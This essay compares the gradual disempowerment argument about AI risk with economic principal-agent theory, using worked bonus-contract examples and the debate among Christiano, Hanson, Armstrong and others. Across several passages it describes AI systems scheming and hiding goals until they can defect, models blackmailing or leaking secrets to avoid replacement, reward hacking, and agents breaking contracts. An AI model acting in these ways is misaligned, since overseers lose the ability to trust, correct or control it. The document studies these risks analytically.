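# Gradual disempowerment arguments compared with principal-agent theory

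## What agency theory says and what the gradual disempowerment argument claims

Principal-agent theory, or agency theory, is the branch of economics that deals with delegation. One party (the principal) wants something done, another party (the agent) does it, and the principal cannot fully see or judge the work. Examples include a company's owners and its managers, clients and their lawyers, and patients and their doctors. The theory took shape in the early 1970s, and political scientists, legal scholars and management researchers have since adopted it.

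Gradual disempowerment is a much newer idea, from the literature on AI risk. The claim is that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions that people used to handle, without a machine revolt or a single day when control changes hands. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made this argument in *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, after circulating a longer version that January.

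Giving work to an AI system is delegation, and losing control of delegated work sounds like the problem agency theorists have studied for fifty years. If it is the same problem, what economists know about how large such losses get and how people contain them also applies to AI. Otherwise, those findings could be falsely reassuring.

### Delegation when the principal cannot see everything

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money, and he did not expect them to guard it as carefully as partners guard their own. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which became a founding text of agency theory, opens with that passage. It defines an agency relationship as a contract in which one or more people engage another person to do something for them and give that person some authority to make decisions.

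The difficulty comes from the agent's authority to decide. In *Agency Theory*, a review for organisation scholars, Eisenhardt (1989) names two conditions that must both hold for an agency problem to exist. The principal's and agent's goals must conflict, and the principal must find it hard or expensive to check what the agent is doing. Eisenhardt notes that without conflicting goals, the agent will do what the principal would like whether or not anyone is watching. If checking is easy, the principal can pay only for the right conduct.

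Agency theory distinguishes two things the principal cannot see, hidden action and hidden information. Hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, is conduct that the principal cannot observe. Eisenhardt's example is a research scientist who spends company time on a private project so complex that management cannot tell it from company work. Hidden information is something the agent knows, about the task or about itself, that the principal does not. In Eisenhardt's example, the scientist claims experience in some specialty and the employer cannot judge the claim.

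Bengt Holmström, who received a Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, encountered hidden information before he became an economist. His prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), recalls his first job, at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. Headquarters wanted a large mathematical model of the whole company to guide its investments, and sent him to the factories to collect the figures. The people there wanted to know which numbers would get their own plant the resources it needed. Within months he had concluded that the project was misguided. He thought reasonable data would have been very difficult to get even if everybody at the factories had meant well. This matters for AI because it suggests that a principal will fail to learn some things even when nobody acts in bad faith.

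*Agency Theory*, a recent review by Zhang and Papagiannidis (2025), lists screening (tests, references, probation) and arrangements that lead agents to sort themselves. For example, an apprenticeship that pays below the market rate at first and well on completion puts off people who do not intend to stay. To address hidden action, the principal can invest in monitoring or tie pay to results. Because results depend partly on luck, tying pay to them makes the agent carry risk.

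Zhang and Papagiannidis also say that the theory performs as expected where objectives are fairly clear, outputs are measurable, contracts are enforceable and monitoring is credible, which is often the case in finance, accounting and market dealings. Where goals are vague, outcomes are hard to measure or several principals want different things, researchers usually recommend weaker financial incentives and additional controls, such as peer review. The gradual disempowerment argument is about whole states and cultures, which are very different from the settings where the theory works best.

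### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling add up three items and call the sum the agency cost:

- what the principal spends on monitoring, which for them includes budget limits and operating rules as well as watching
- what the agent spends on guarantees that it will not harm the principal, or will make good the harm (they call this bonding)
- the residual loss, meaning the money value to the principal of whatever divergence is left over after all that.

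A homeowner who hires a builder to put in a kitchen pays a surveyor to inspect the work. The builder buys insurance and offers a warranty. The kitchen still differs a little from the one the owner would have built with the builder's skills. In agency theory, all three are costs of delegating the work.

A principal can often shift agency costs from one category to another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which applies Jensen and Meckling's scheme to AI agents, gives the example of widening the set of actions an AI system may take. Monitoring costs fall because the principal reviews less, but the residual loss rises because more actions can go wrong.

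Agency cost is measured against an imaginary agent who makes exactly the decisions that suit the principal and needs no supervision. Jensen and Meckling think this standard generally can't be met at zero cost, so a positive agency cost doesn't mean that delegating was a mistake. The owner with the slightly wrong kitchen may still be far better off than if he had built it himself. Agency costs can even grow in absolute terms while principals get richer each year by delegating more, as long as the gains grow faster than the costs.

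The outside option, which the technical papers call reservation utility, is what the agent would get by refusing the job or leaving it. The principal has to offer at least that much, and often more. The agency rent is what the agent gains above the least it would accept for doing the job. Unlike a surveyor's fee, rent uses up no resources, because it only transfers value from the principal to the agent.

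### The two conditions, and an example

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, formulated the hidden-action problem in a way researchers still use. Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, start from his formulation to analyze the relationship between a client, a wealth manager and the manager's AI system.

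The agent privately chooses how hard to work. Effort and luck together produce a result. The principal sees the result and not the effort, and she has to fix in advance how much she will pay for each possible result. She looks for the payment schedule that leaves her the most, under two conditions:

1. The agent must be willing to take the job. Expected pay, less the cost of the effort, has to be at least as good as the outside option.
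2. The agent must prefer working to shirking. Under the schedule on offer, the effort the principal wants has to be the effort that leaves the agent best off.

In symbols, let s(x) be the pay for result x, u the agent's utility from pay, c(e) the cost of effort e, and U the outside option. The conditions are then

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ U

E[u(s(x)) | e] − c(e) ≥ E[u(s(x)) | e′] − c(e′), for every other effort e′.

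If the principal could observe effort, she could drop the second condition, because she could pay for effort and penalise its absence. Her entire loss from hidden action comes from having to satisfy that condition.

For example, suppose a task is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The probability of success is 0.8 if the agent makes an effort and 0.4 if it doesn't. Effort costs the agent 10. The agent's outside option is worth 0, and it cares only about its average pay. Pay cannot be negative, because the agent has no savings for the principal to take.

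A principal who could see effort would pay 10 for it, collect 80 on average, and keep 70.

A principal who cannot see effort pays nothing for failure and a bonus b for success. An agent who works can expect 0.8b − 10. An agent who shirks can expect 0.4b, since the task sometimes succeeds anyway. Working is at least as good when

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 25.

So the bonus has to be at least 25. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, twice the cost of the effort. The agent earns a rent of 10, and the principal keeps 60 instead of 70. She still prefers to pay the bonus, because without it the agent would shirk and she would get an average of 40.

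The rent comes from the agent's option to shirk. If the bonus is 25, an agent who does nothing still collects it four times in ten, for an average of 10. To get the agent to work hard, the principal has to leave it at least that well off when it does.

Suppose the principal now checks the agent's work. She catches shirking half the time and then pays nothing, and she never wrongly accuses an agent who worked. The expected bonus from shirking drops to 0.2b, so the condition becomes 0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.2b, and the lowest workable bonus falls to 16.7. More generally, if she catches shirking with probability q, the lowest workable bonus is 25/(1 + q).

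| Chance of catching shirking | Bonus | Expected pay | Agent's rent | Principal keeps, before the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.9 | 13.2 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 69.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Here, monitoring that catches only half of all shirking removes two thirds of the rent and is worth up to 6.7. Perfect detection is worth only another 3.3.

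The rent also depends on the agent's outside option. If the agent could clear 10 elsewhere, a bonus of 25 would contain no rent, because the principal would have to pay 20 on average even if she could see everything the agent did. Hidden action would therefore cost her nothing extra.

So far the principal's loss has been the agent's gain, and the two together still get 70, but their total can also fall. Suppose a shirking agent succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, so that success is weaker evidence of effort. The bonus then has to rise to 50 and expected pay to 40, which leaves the principal with 40. She does better by paying nothing and taking the 60 she can expect without effort. Effort would have added 20 to the expected result at a cost of 10, so without it the two together get 60 instead of 70.

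#### Where the difficulty comes from

Monitoring is worthwhile in this example only because negative pay is banned, since an agent without savings cannot buy the job. Without the ban, the principal could charge the agent a flat 70 for the right to keep whatever the task yields. The agent would then work, because it would keep the extra 40 of expected value, and would end up with 80 − 70 − 10 = 0, the same as its outside option. The principal would get her 70 without monitoring. Holmström describes this in his lecture as renting the technology to the agent. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved the general result that monitoring brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk.

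In Holmström's 1979 paper, the difficulty comes from risk instead. The agent dislikes gambles, so tying pay more closely to results makes the job less attractive, and the principal has to compensate for that. Holmström gives the example of a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. With the numbers he picks, the best contract when effort is hidden produces half as much effort as the best contract when it is visible, and a weighted sum of the two parties' welfare falls by a quarter, from 3/4 to 9/16.

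Extra information helps in either setting. Holmström showed that a further signal is worth using in the contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action that the result does not. In insurance, for example, if precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss provides no further information about the precautions once the burglary is known. The policy should therefore have a deductible, and the insurer should pay for all the damage above it.

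Bonus pay has limits in agency theory. After decades of work on incentives, Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and that it is typically best to avoid them. He points to Wells Fargo, the American bank, where powerful incentives aimed at the wrong thing led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

The model also assumes, usually without comment, that the principal writes the contract. In the example she can always offer nothing and take 40, or not assign the task at all. Hidden action reduces what she gains from delegating, but it cannot leave her worse off than if she had not delegated, because she sets the terms and would decline if she foresaw that outcome.

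### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues begin with something larger than a contract. Their subject is what they call societal systems: the economy, states, culture. Nobody hired these systems and nobody runs them as a whole, yet they have so far served people tolerably well. The argument asks why that is, and whether the reasons would survive the spread of AI. In outline, it consists of six claims:

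1. People take part in large societal systems that shape the collective future, and at present these systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep the systems in line. People steer them explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. And the systems depend on human labour and human thinking, which ties them to human needs implicitly.
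3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, and widen the gap.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make trouble in the others worse. Economic power, for instance, can buy political influence, which can bring more economic power.
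6. If several systems drift in this way together, humans could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, perhaps for good. The authors would count that as an existential catastrophe.

The gradual disempowerment argument depends mostly on implicit influence, the less familiar of the two kinds. A government that holds no elections still needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in the army, so it has some reason to keep them healthy, educated and not too angry. Nobody has to intend this or enforce it. Something similar is true of a company, which needs staff who will turn up and customers with wages to spend. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people overlook this kind of influence because no one has ever seen a society without it.

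Explicit influence, such as voting and consumer choice, depends partly on the need for human work. Consumers need an income, which for most people is a wage, and a vote counts for more when voters could also strike. A fall in the need for human work would therefore weaken explicit and implicit influence at the same time, even if electoral law stayed the same.

How bad the result would be depends on whether disempowerment is relative or absolute. Disempowerment is relative when humans lose influence compared with AI systems, though they may live better than before. Suppose people's income drops from 60 percent of an economy to 10 percent while the economy grows tenfold. They are now two thirds richer but have lost most of their influence over what the economy produces. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need, however large the economy has become.

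Getting from the relative kind to the absolute kind requires further assumptions. For example, AI-run businesses would have to outbid people for land and energy, and governments would have to have lost the will or the ability to intervene. The claim that the systems affect one another is meant to support these assumptions, since a weakened public can no longer rely on politics to repair the harm markets do. But the systems could also affect one another in ways that help people. A state that still answers to its voters can tax the AI-run part of the economy and share out the proceeds. The final claim is therefore much less secure than the one about implicit influence, and a reader can accept the first five claims as real tendencies and still doubt that they end in catastrophe.

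### Drift without disobedience

The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe can occur gradually while each AI system follows its instructions. It requires neither a sudden leap in AI capabilities nor an AI that turns against its operators.

In a variation on the bonus example, an AI system replaces the human agent. It succeeds just as often, 80 percent of the time, costs 5 to run, and needs no bonus, so the principal keeps 75 instead of 60. The agency rent is gone because there is nobody to motivate, and by the usual measures this delegation is close to perfect. But the person who used to do the job has lost a rent of 10 and can no longer make the principal worse off by not working, and neither loss appears in the principal's accounts.

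If a single firm replaces a worker with AI, an economist would reasonably expect that worker to find something else to do, and would probably be right. But the worker's outside option depends on what other employers will pay, and if they have all made the same replacement, it shrinks for everyone at once. Each principal has got what she asked for, but people as a group have less to bargain with, including many of the principals, who may themselves work for somebody.

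An obedient system can also go wrong in a more familiar way, which is easy to confuse with the first. Kurz and colleagues ran a simulation in which an AI system chose portfolios and service levels for constructed wealth-management clients. When the instructions left out a client's liabilities, optimising faithfully for those instructions broke the client's liquidity requirement in two cases. Agency theorists can fairly easily classify this as residual loss because the principal herself ends up with something she did not want, whereas in the replacement example she is delighted with the result.

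The gradual disempowerment argument does not depend on whether present AI systems are obedient. Obedient AI is enough to start the process, though AI with aims of its own would make it worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) holds that most AI agents today arguably have no hidden agenda, although they can still behave in undesirable ways. It adds that agents may well come to have hidden agendas once they act for many different parties whose aims are unknown.

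### One problem or two

Many people already treat AI as an agency problem. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, analyses AI agents using principal-agent economics and the common law of agency. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, suggest that where agency models fit an AI risk scenario, one can use them to judge how plausible the scenario is, and use agency rents to measure what the principal stands to lose. The economist Robin Hanson had already argued, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), that these rents are typically limited and modest.

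Jensen and Meckling's text supports both sides. They argue that the agency problem exists in all organisations and all cooperative efforts, and that agency costs can arise even where it is unclear who is the principal and who is the agent. On that reading, the theory could cover almost anything, including a whole society that relies on AI. But they also warn against treating an organisation as a person with motives. They write that a firm behaves like a market, whose behaviour is the outcome of a complex equilibrium process. If that is true of a firm, it is surely true of an economy, which makes it hard to identify the agent that humanity has engaged, or the contract.

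The principal is no easier to name. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), which applies the theory to public administration, lists a unified principal who can set the terms of delegation as one of the standard model's core assumptions. In the bonus example, that ability limits the principal's losses. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take the ability away from a very large number of people who never acted as one principal.

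Is the gradual disempowerment argument agency theory under a new name? If not, which of the theory's conclusions have to change?

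## The view that delegating to AI is an ordinary agency problem

Hanson argued in 2019 that delegating to AI is an ordinary agency problem, six years before Kulveit and colleagues published their argument about gradual disempowerment. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose scenario resembles theirs in many ways. If Hanson is right, people will lose something whenever they delegate to AI, as they do with human agents, but will usually gain more than they lose.

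### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) supposes that developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators intend. He then describes a slow decline and a sudden breakdown that could follow.

The slow decline comes from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob find out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because nobody can quickly test whether the help worked. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expects it to help most with goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, but also by suppressing complaints. A company can raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

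For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually this becomes too complicated for them and they hand it to AI as well, which again pursues something measurable. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time. Christiano says that in the short term this looks much like corporate lobbying, or like principal-agent problems in human institutions.

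The sudden breakdown comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and scoring well helps a system gain influence. Developers who favour systems that seem nice may only teach influence-seeking systems to seem nice. Christiano doesn't know how often such systems would arise, but he finds it very plausible that they would by default. These systems would stay useful and look harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack made many automated systems fail together. If people could no longer recover from those failures, the influence-seeking systems would have little reason to cooperate. In a version without bloodshed, military leaders issue an order and find that the automated forces don't follow it.

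### Hanson's reply

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson reads Christiano as fearing that agency rents and other agency losses will grow until people are far worse off than before they had capable AI. He distinguishes this from what he calls a well-known concern, that AI systems more useful than people might earn more, save, and collectively come to own most capital.

Hanson finds it more plausible that losses grow in proportion to the activity. They do in the bonus example, where the principal keeps 60 of the 70 she could have had if she had seen the agent's effort. If the value of the task and the cost of effort both double, she keeps 120 of 140, so she still loses one seventh. If only the value of the task rises, the loss stays at 10 and becomes a smaller share of what she could have had. Delegating would leave her worse off than never delegating only if losses grew faster than the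 value of the work for long enough to overtake it.

Hanson also argues that if great intelligence alone made agents ruinous, economists' models of agency should show it. These models typically assume perfectly rational agents, who reason correctly in every situation, yet the rents in them are typically limited and modest. The agent in the bonus example already finds its best response to any bonus on offer, so a cleverer one could not get more out of the principal.

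This step has a gap. A commenter on a later reply to Hanson pointed out that if every agent in a model is perfectly rational, intelligence never varies, so economists can't use the model to study the effects of greater intelligence. These agents also choose from a short list of actions that the economist wrote, while much of a clever agent's advantage in real life comes from thinking of actions that the economist didn't list.

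Hanson also imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable agents would leave the child worse off on average, and Hanson suspects they would leave the child better off. The example is useful because, unlike the models, it includes a principal much less capable than the agent.

He concludes that anyone who says AI differs radically from the cases in the principal-agent literature should explain why, since he counted 234,000 papers on Google Scholar with the keyword "principal-agent". He allows that something special about AI might justify Christiano's claims, but writes that even then it would be too early to work on the problem before knowing the details. His objection about timing was stronger in 2019 than it is now, when researchers can run agency experiments on widely used AI systems.

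A supporter of Hanson could add that organisations have used more measurable targets and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, while most people's lives have improved.

Christiano later told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario doesn't require extreme rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and people would then face a new competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People could therefore lose relative power even if Hanson's scaling argument is entirely correct.

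### The factors that make agency harder

Hanson lists the conditions under which economists have found agency relations more difficult. He doesn't go through them for AI, which could plausibly make most of them better or worse.

| Agency is harder when | AI could make this worse because | AI could ease this because |
|---|---|---|
| more of what agents know and do is hidden from principals and other agents | people cannot read most of what a model computes | operators can log a system's actions and rerun it on test tasks |
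| information about outcomes is noisier | AI takes on work with late or hard-to-measure results | AI makes some measurement cheaper |
| the link between effort and outcomes is noisier | results of many interacting systems are hard to trace to one of them | operators can repeat a task until luck averages out |
| principals and agents are impatient and averse to risk | competition may make principals more impatient | an AI system has no obvious need to dislike risk |
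| agents are more unique | a firm that has built its work around one system can't easily switch | copies are cheap, and other developers offer rival systems |
| principals can threaten more extreme outcomes | operators can delete or retrain a system | the threat may mean nothing to the system |
| agents can coordinate more easily | copies of a model may behave alike and can exchange messages quickly | operators can keep copies apart |

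The entry on extreme threats is surprising, since harsher penalties would help the principal in the bonus example. Hanson doesn't explain it.

Hidden information and coordination seem the most likely to get worse. Competition is the strongest reason for optimism, because an AI system is so easy to copy, but competition between identical agents has a limited effect. Suppose a rival in the bonus example offers to do the job for a bonus of 20 instead of 25. It would earn 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 by working and 0.4 × 20 = 8 by shirking, so the principal should expect it to shirk. An exact copy could not credibly accept less than 25, though a rival with a lower cost of effort could.

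A principal can also use copies to detect shirking by giving two of them the same task. If luck affects both equally, a difference in their results suggests that one shirked. This fails if they shirk together, which copies of one model are especially likely to do.

### Scheming in the language of agency theory

A recent defence of the view comes from a position paper on systems in which one language model divides up a job, assigns the parts to other models and combines their answers. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the supervising model is a principal and the others are its agents. They say the same about a person who supervises AI agents directly. They identify three sources of hidden information:

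- **Limited context.** A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once. Each agent works from material that its supervisor hasn't seen, and the supervisor couldn't take in everything that all the agents have seen.
- **Opaque models.** Someone with access to a model can read the numbers that make it up, but working out what those numbers compute is very difficult.
- **Selectively shown reasoning.** A model usually gives its explanation after the fact, and even the reasoning it writes out may not be what led to its answer.

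A human supervisor also has limited time, so monitoring is impractical if checking the work takes longer than doing it. Rauba and colleagues consider the objection that better technology could make everything visible. They reply that monitoring is likely to stay costly, and that if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. The second claim is too strong. In the bonus example, the principal gains most from delegating when she can see everything, because she still needs somebody to do the work.

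An agency problem also requires the principal and agent to have conflicting goals. For evidence of such conflict, Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments, including simulations in which models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

Rauba and colleagues then apply principal-agent theory to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with its principal's. AI researchers distinguish "covert subversion", where the system is already working against the principal and hiding it, from "deferred subversion", where it behaves well to gain trust and autonomy to use later. Rauba and colleagues consider both labels unnecessary, since they see covert subversion as hidden action and deferred subversion as hidden information about the agent's type, like a seller hiding the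 faults of a used car.

That distinction normally depends on whether the problem arises before or after the parties sign a contract. For example, a seller hides faults before the sale, while an employee shirks after being hired. Rauba and colleagues admit that "contract" is ill-defined for a language model, and suggest treating public release as the equivalent of signing.

The paper proposes remedies from mechanism design, the part of economics that works out which rules would lead self-interested parties to a desired result. A designer can restrict the possible outcomes, or attach rewards and penalties to them. The paper lists the familiar measures of monitoring, feedback on results and screening. Its worked example is another bonus contract, for a worker in a gold mine, and it gives no equivalent example for a language model. It leaves to future research how to get AI agents to reveal their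 capabilities, when to trigger audits, and whether reputation scores or tournaments would work.

### Whether the theory predicts anything new

Agency theory mostly gives new names to what researchers already knew about scheming. Christiano wrote in 2019 that a system might behave well in order to gain influence, and that testing for good behaviour could encourage the appearance of it. The distinction between hidden action and hidden type is still practical, because monitoring can't catch an agent that hasn't yet done anything wrong, but researchers already capture this with the labels "covert" and "deferred".

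Agency theorists do better with incentives they can put into numbers. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a prediction from Holmström's work on teams. Two agents each face a choice with one dangerous option they can't see. An agent can reveal the danger to its partner, but has to pay a cost k and give up an easy reward of 0.35. Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the share α of the team's reward that went to the model. With his numbers, revealing the danger earns the model α, so a self-interested agent should do it only when

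α > 0.35 + k.

The team as a whole gains from it even when α is lower. Across nine values of k, the share at which GPT-5.6 Sol switched differed from the prediction by an average of 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 did not follow the prediction. It revealed the danger in 97.9 percent of the cases where this cost it more than it gained, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus 4.8 did the same in 46.3 percent of such cases, despite its accurate switching point. Their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. But when Malenfant let both agents act freely, the rate at which Fable revealed the danger fell from 55.6 percent at no cost to 5.6 percent at a cost of 0.15. The theory therefore predicted some models' behaviour precisely, while Fable's depended heavily on the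 set-up. Because the rewards were only points in a game, the results are better evidence of whether models can follow a stated incentive than of what they would pursue in ordinary use.

Another part of the study produced a small version of Christiano's slow decline. An automatic procedure rewrote the instructions for another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the rate of paying to reveal dangers fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on the dangerous option always having the highest displayed value. In two variations that changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5 percent in one and zero in the other.

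Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, connect this kind of failure to Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 proof that agents move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They acknowledge that the insight is old, but add an index that compares how strongly an AI system's training pushes it towards each quality of its work with how much the principal values that quality. Employers can rarely calculate this for an employee, but developers can often calculate how a reward model (the program that scores an AI system during training) responds to each quality.

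Suppose a principal cares equally about a report's accuracy and readability, but the evaluation covers only readability. Suppose also that each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so an even split of effort is best. If the evaluation and the principal's real wishes influence the agent equally, the agent will spend 80 percent of its effort on readability, and the report will lose about 5 percent of its value. If the evaluation has 90 percent of the influence, the agent will spend 99 percent of its effort on readability, and the loss will be about 23 percent. So a very lopsided split of effort can still produce a fairly modest loss, much as Hanson would expect.

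Wang and Huang also give a reason why losses might grow faster than the activity. An agent with 10 tools can combine them in 45 pairs, and one with 100 tools in 4,950, so evaluators who add checks tool by tool will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong. Hanson asked for this kind of argument. It can't show that the losses would be catastrophic, though, because quality in Wang and Huang's model never falls below zero. Neglected work is therefore worthless at worst, whereas Christiano describes work that does harm. The index also requires the principal's true priorities. Developers would have to get these from experts or users, and for Christiano's hard-to-measure goals these priorities are difficult to state.

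Economists have also used the theory to find problems specific to AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) examines an agent that secretly chooses both which model to use and how much computation to spend, and proposes a contract to address this. But remedies that work on people don't always work on AI agents. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) deals with hold-up, where one party invests less because it fears that the other will later demand better terms. A type of contract that had raised investment in an experiment with people failed to protect investment between two AI agents.

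### Armstrong's objection about enforcement

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) responds to Hanson's example of a child monarch with historical ones. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the ten-year-old king Athitayawong reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him.

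Armstrong argues that economists mostly study agents in places with strong institutions, where somebody punishes the worst behaviour. Modest rents depend on that punishment. In the bonus example, the worst thing the agent can do is shirk. Suppose that after a success it can also keep the whole 100 and disappear. It will hand over the 100 in exchange for its bonus of 25 only if the punishment it expects (the chance of getting caught times the severity) is at least as bad for it as losing 75. With no punishment, the bonus would have to be 100 and the principal would keep nothing. A regent can take the kingdom as well as the proceeds of the task, which leaves the principal worse off than if she had never delegated.

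Commenters objected that a list of deposed children proves little because it leaves out the ministers who served loyally. One proposed comparing how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. If the rates are the same, a large gap in ability between principal and agent may not matter much. Armstrong replied that he had used depositions as an example of an agency problem that economists rarely include. The objection doesn't refute this narrower claim, but the claim doesn't establish how likely such a betrayal is. Another commenter thought Hanson had answered the wrong question, because even if the average agent is safe, one very powerful agent can do enormous damage.

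Whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by AI is a separate question, as Armstrong says. Courts would first have to know whom to hold responsible. The law article *How to Count AIs* argues that governing AI agents directly requires sorting millions of AI entities into distinct, persistent units with stable goals. It proposes a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, that could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Courts also need evidence. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the American think tank AEI, observes that AI could make detailed contracts much cheaper to write, but that nobody can enforce a contract without evidence of a breach.

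Current AI agents don't reliably keep their promises without enforcement. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found in experiments that they broke contracts when it was convenient. Telling them not to, or having them deal with each other repeatedly, reduced breaches but often meant they achieved substantially less. The paper concludes that an economy of AI agents will need real institutional incentives.

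### Whether people would stop using such agents

Carlier and Davidson make a simple argument that counters Armstrong's. If people couldn't hold AI agents to their terms, they would soon notice and stop using them, so we should expect enforcement to work wherever AI is in use. This argument has some force, since firms drop unreliable suppliers, and few customers would use an AI agent that regularly stole their money.

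However, the argument depends on people discovering problems in time. An agent that behaves well until it can gain from betrayal gives no warning. Christiano also thinks that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a wider response.

People may also be unable to stop delegating. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would have no other way to get the work done, and the system as a whole could prevent them from undoing the change.

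Firms may not want to stop delegating to AI agents, because they get the benefits while others bear most of the risk. Suppose 1,000 firms each gain 15 by using AI agents they can't hold to agreed terms, and each firm's decision adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs the firms 10,000 in total. Each decision then costs the group 100 on average, but the firm that makes it bears only 0.1 of that. If all the firms use these agents, each gains 15 and loses 100 on average, but if only one firm gave them up, it would be worse off.

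## The view that agency theory applies only once its assumptions are changed

Armstrong questioned agency theory's assumption that somebody will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson examined several other assumptions in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, after discussing the question with Christiano, Hanson and a number of economists. They accept that delegating to AI resembles the problem economists study, but they think economists built their models for such different situations that the existing results provide little evidence about AI, whether reassuring or alarming. They are more hopeful about new models.

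### Losses that come after the work is done

Because ordinary agency rents are enough for Christiano's scenario, Carlier and Davidson conclude that most of the damage happens later, outside what an agency model covers. They give the example of a worker who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer. The shooting is very bad for the employer, but it doesn't count as part of the worker's rent.

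Agency theory can therefore help estimate how much AI systems might gain from their work, but not what they would do with those gains. The amount still matters. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that agency rents are "what makes the AI rich", and that computers wouldn't become rich merely by being superhuman. Hanson agrees, and compares AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence. He expects that most of the wealth AI generates could likewise go to its owners.

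It isn't obvious what it would mean for an AI system to keep a rent. An employee can take it as salary or free time, and can save the salary for years. A system whose operator switches it off after each task can't easily keep anything from one task to the next, but other systems might hold money, computer hardware or influence over people.

Carlier and Davidson also admit they aren't sure why people should care about their share of influence rather than their total influence. Their tentative answer is that resources are finite, so one party's gain in influence reduces another's. If that's right, relative disempowerment can eventually reduce what people can get in absolute terms.

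The gradual disempowerment argument assumes even less than Christiano's scenario does. In the bonus example, the rent disappeared when an AI system replaced the worker, but the worker still lost bargaining power. A proof that AI systems earn no rents would therefore weaken Christiano's scenario without answering Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

### Whether imperfect monitoring creates rents

Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents will get some rents if interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked for a source. He had found a standard model with both conditions in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent gets no rent. He also expected competing agents to accept ever lower pay until no rent was left. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could", but replied that competition is almost never perfect enough to eliminate rents.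 Wei Dai still wanted to see a model in which imperfect monitoring creates a rent even when the agent has no other advantage.

The bonus example supports him, since the rent disappears once the agent has enough savings to buy the job. In Holmström's model, where the agent dislikes risk, hidden effort leaves the principal worse off, but the agent does no better than it would with its outside option. Imperfect monitoring therefore produces a rent only in combination with some other condition, such as an agent too poor to pay for failure.

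Lack of competition isn't the only such condition, because an identical rival in the bonus example could not credibly work for less than 25. Economists have studied similar cases as efficiency wages, the high wages employers offer when incentives to work are especially important. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, treats them as a special situation where the usual two conditions on a contract apply less straightforwardly.

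An AI system without property resembles the agent without savings. Whether it would earn a rent depends on whether it responds to rewards and can keep them.

### Principals who don't know what the agent can do

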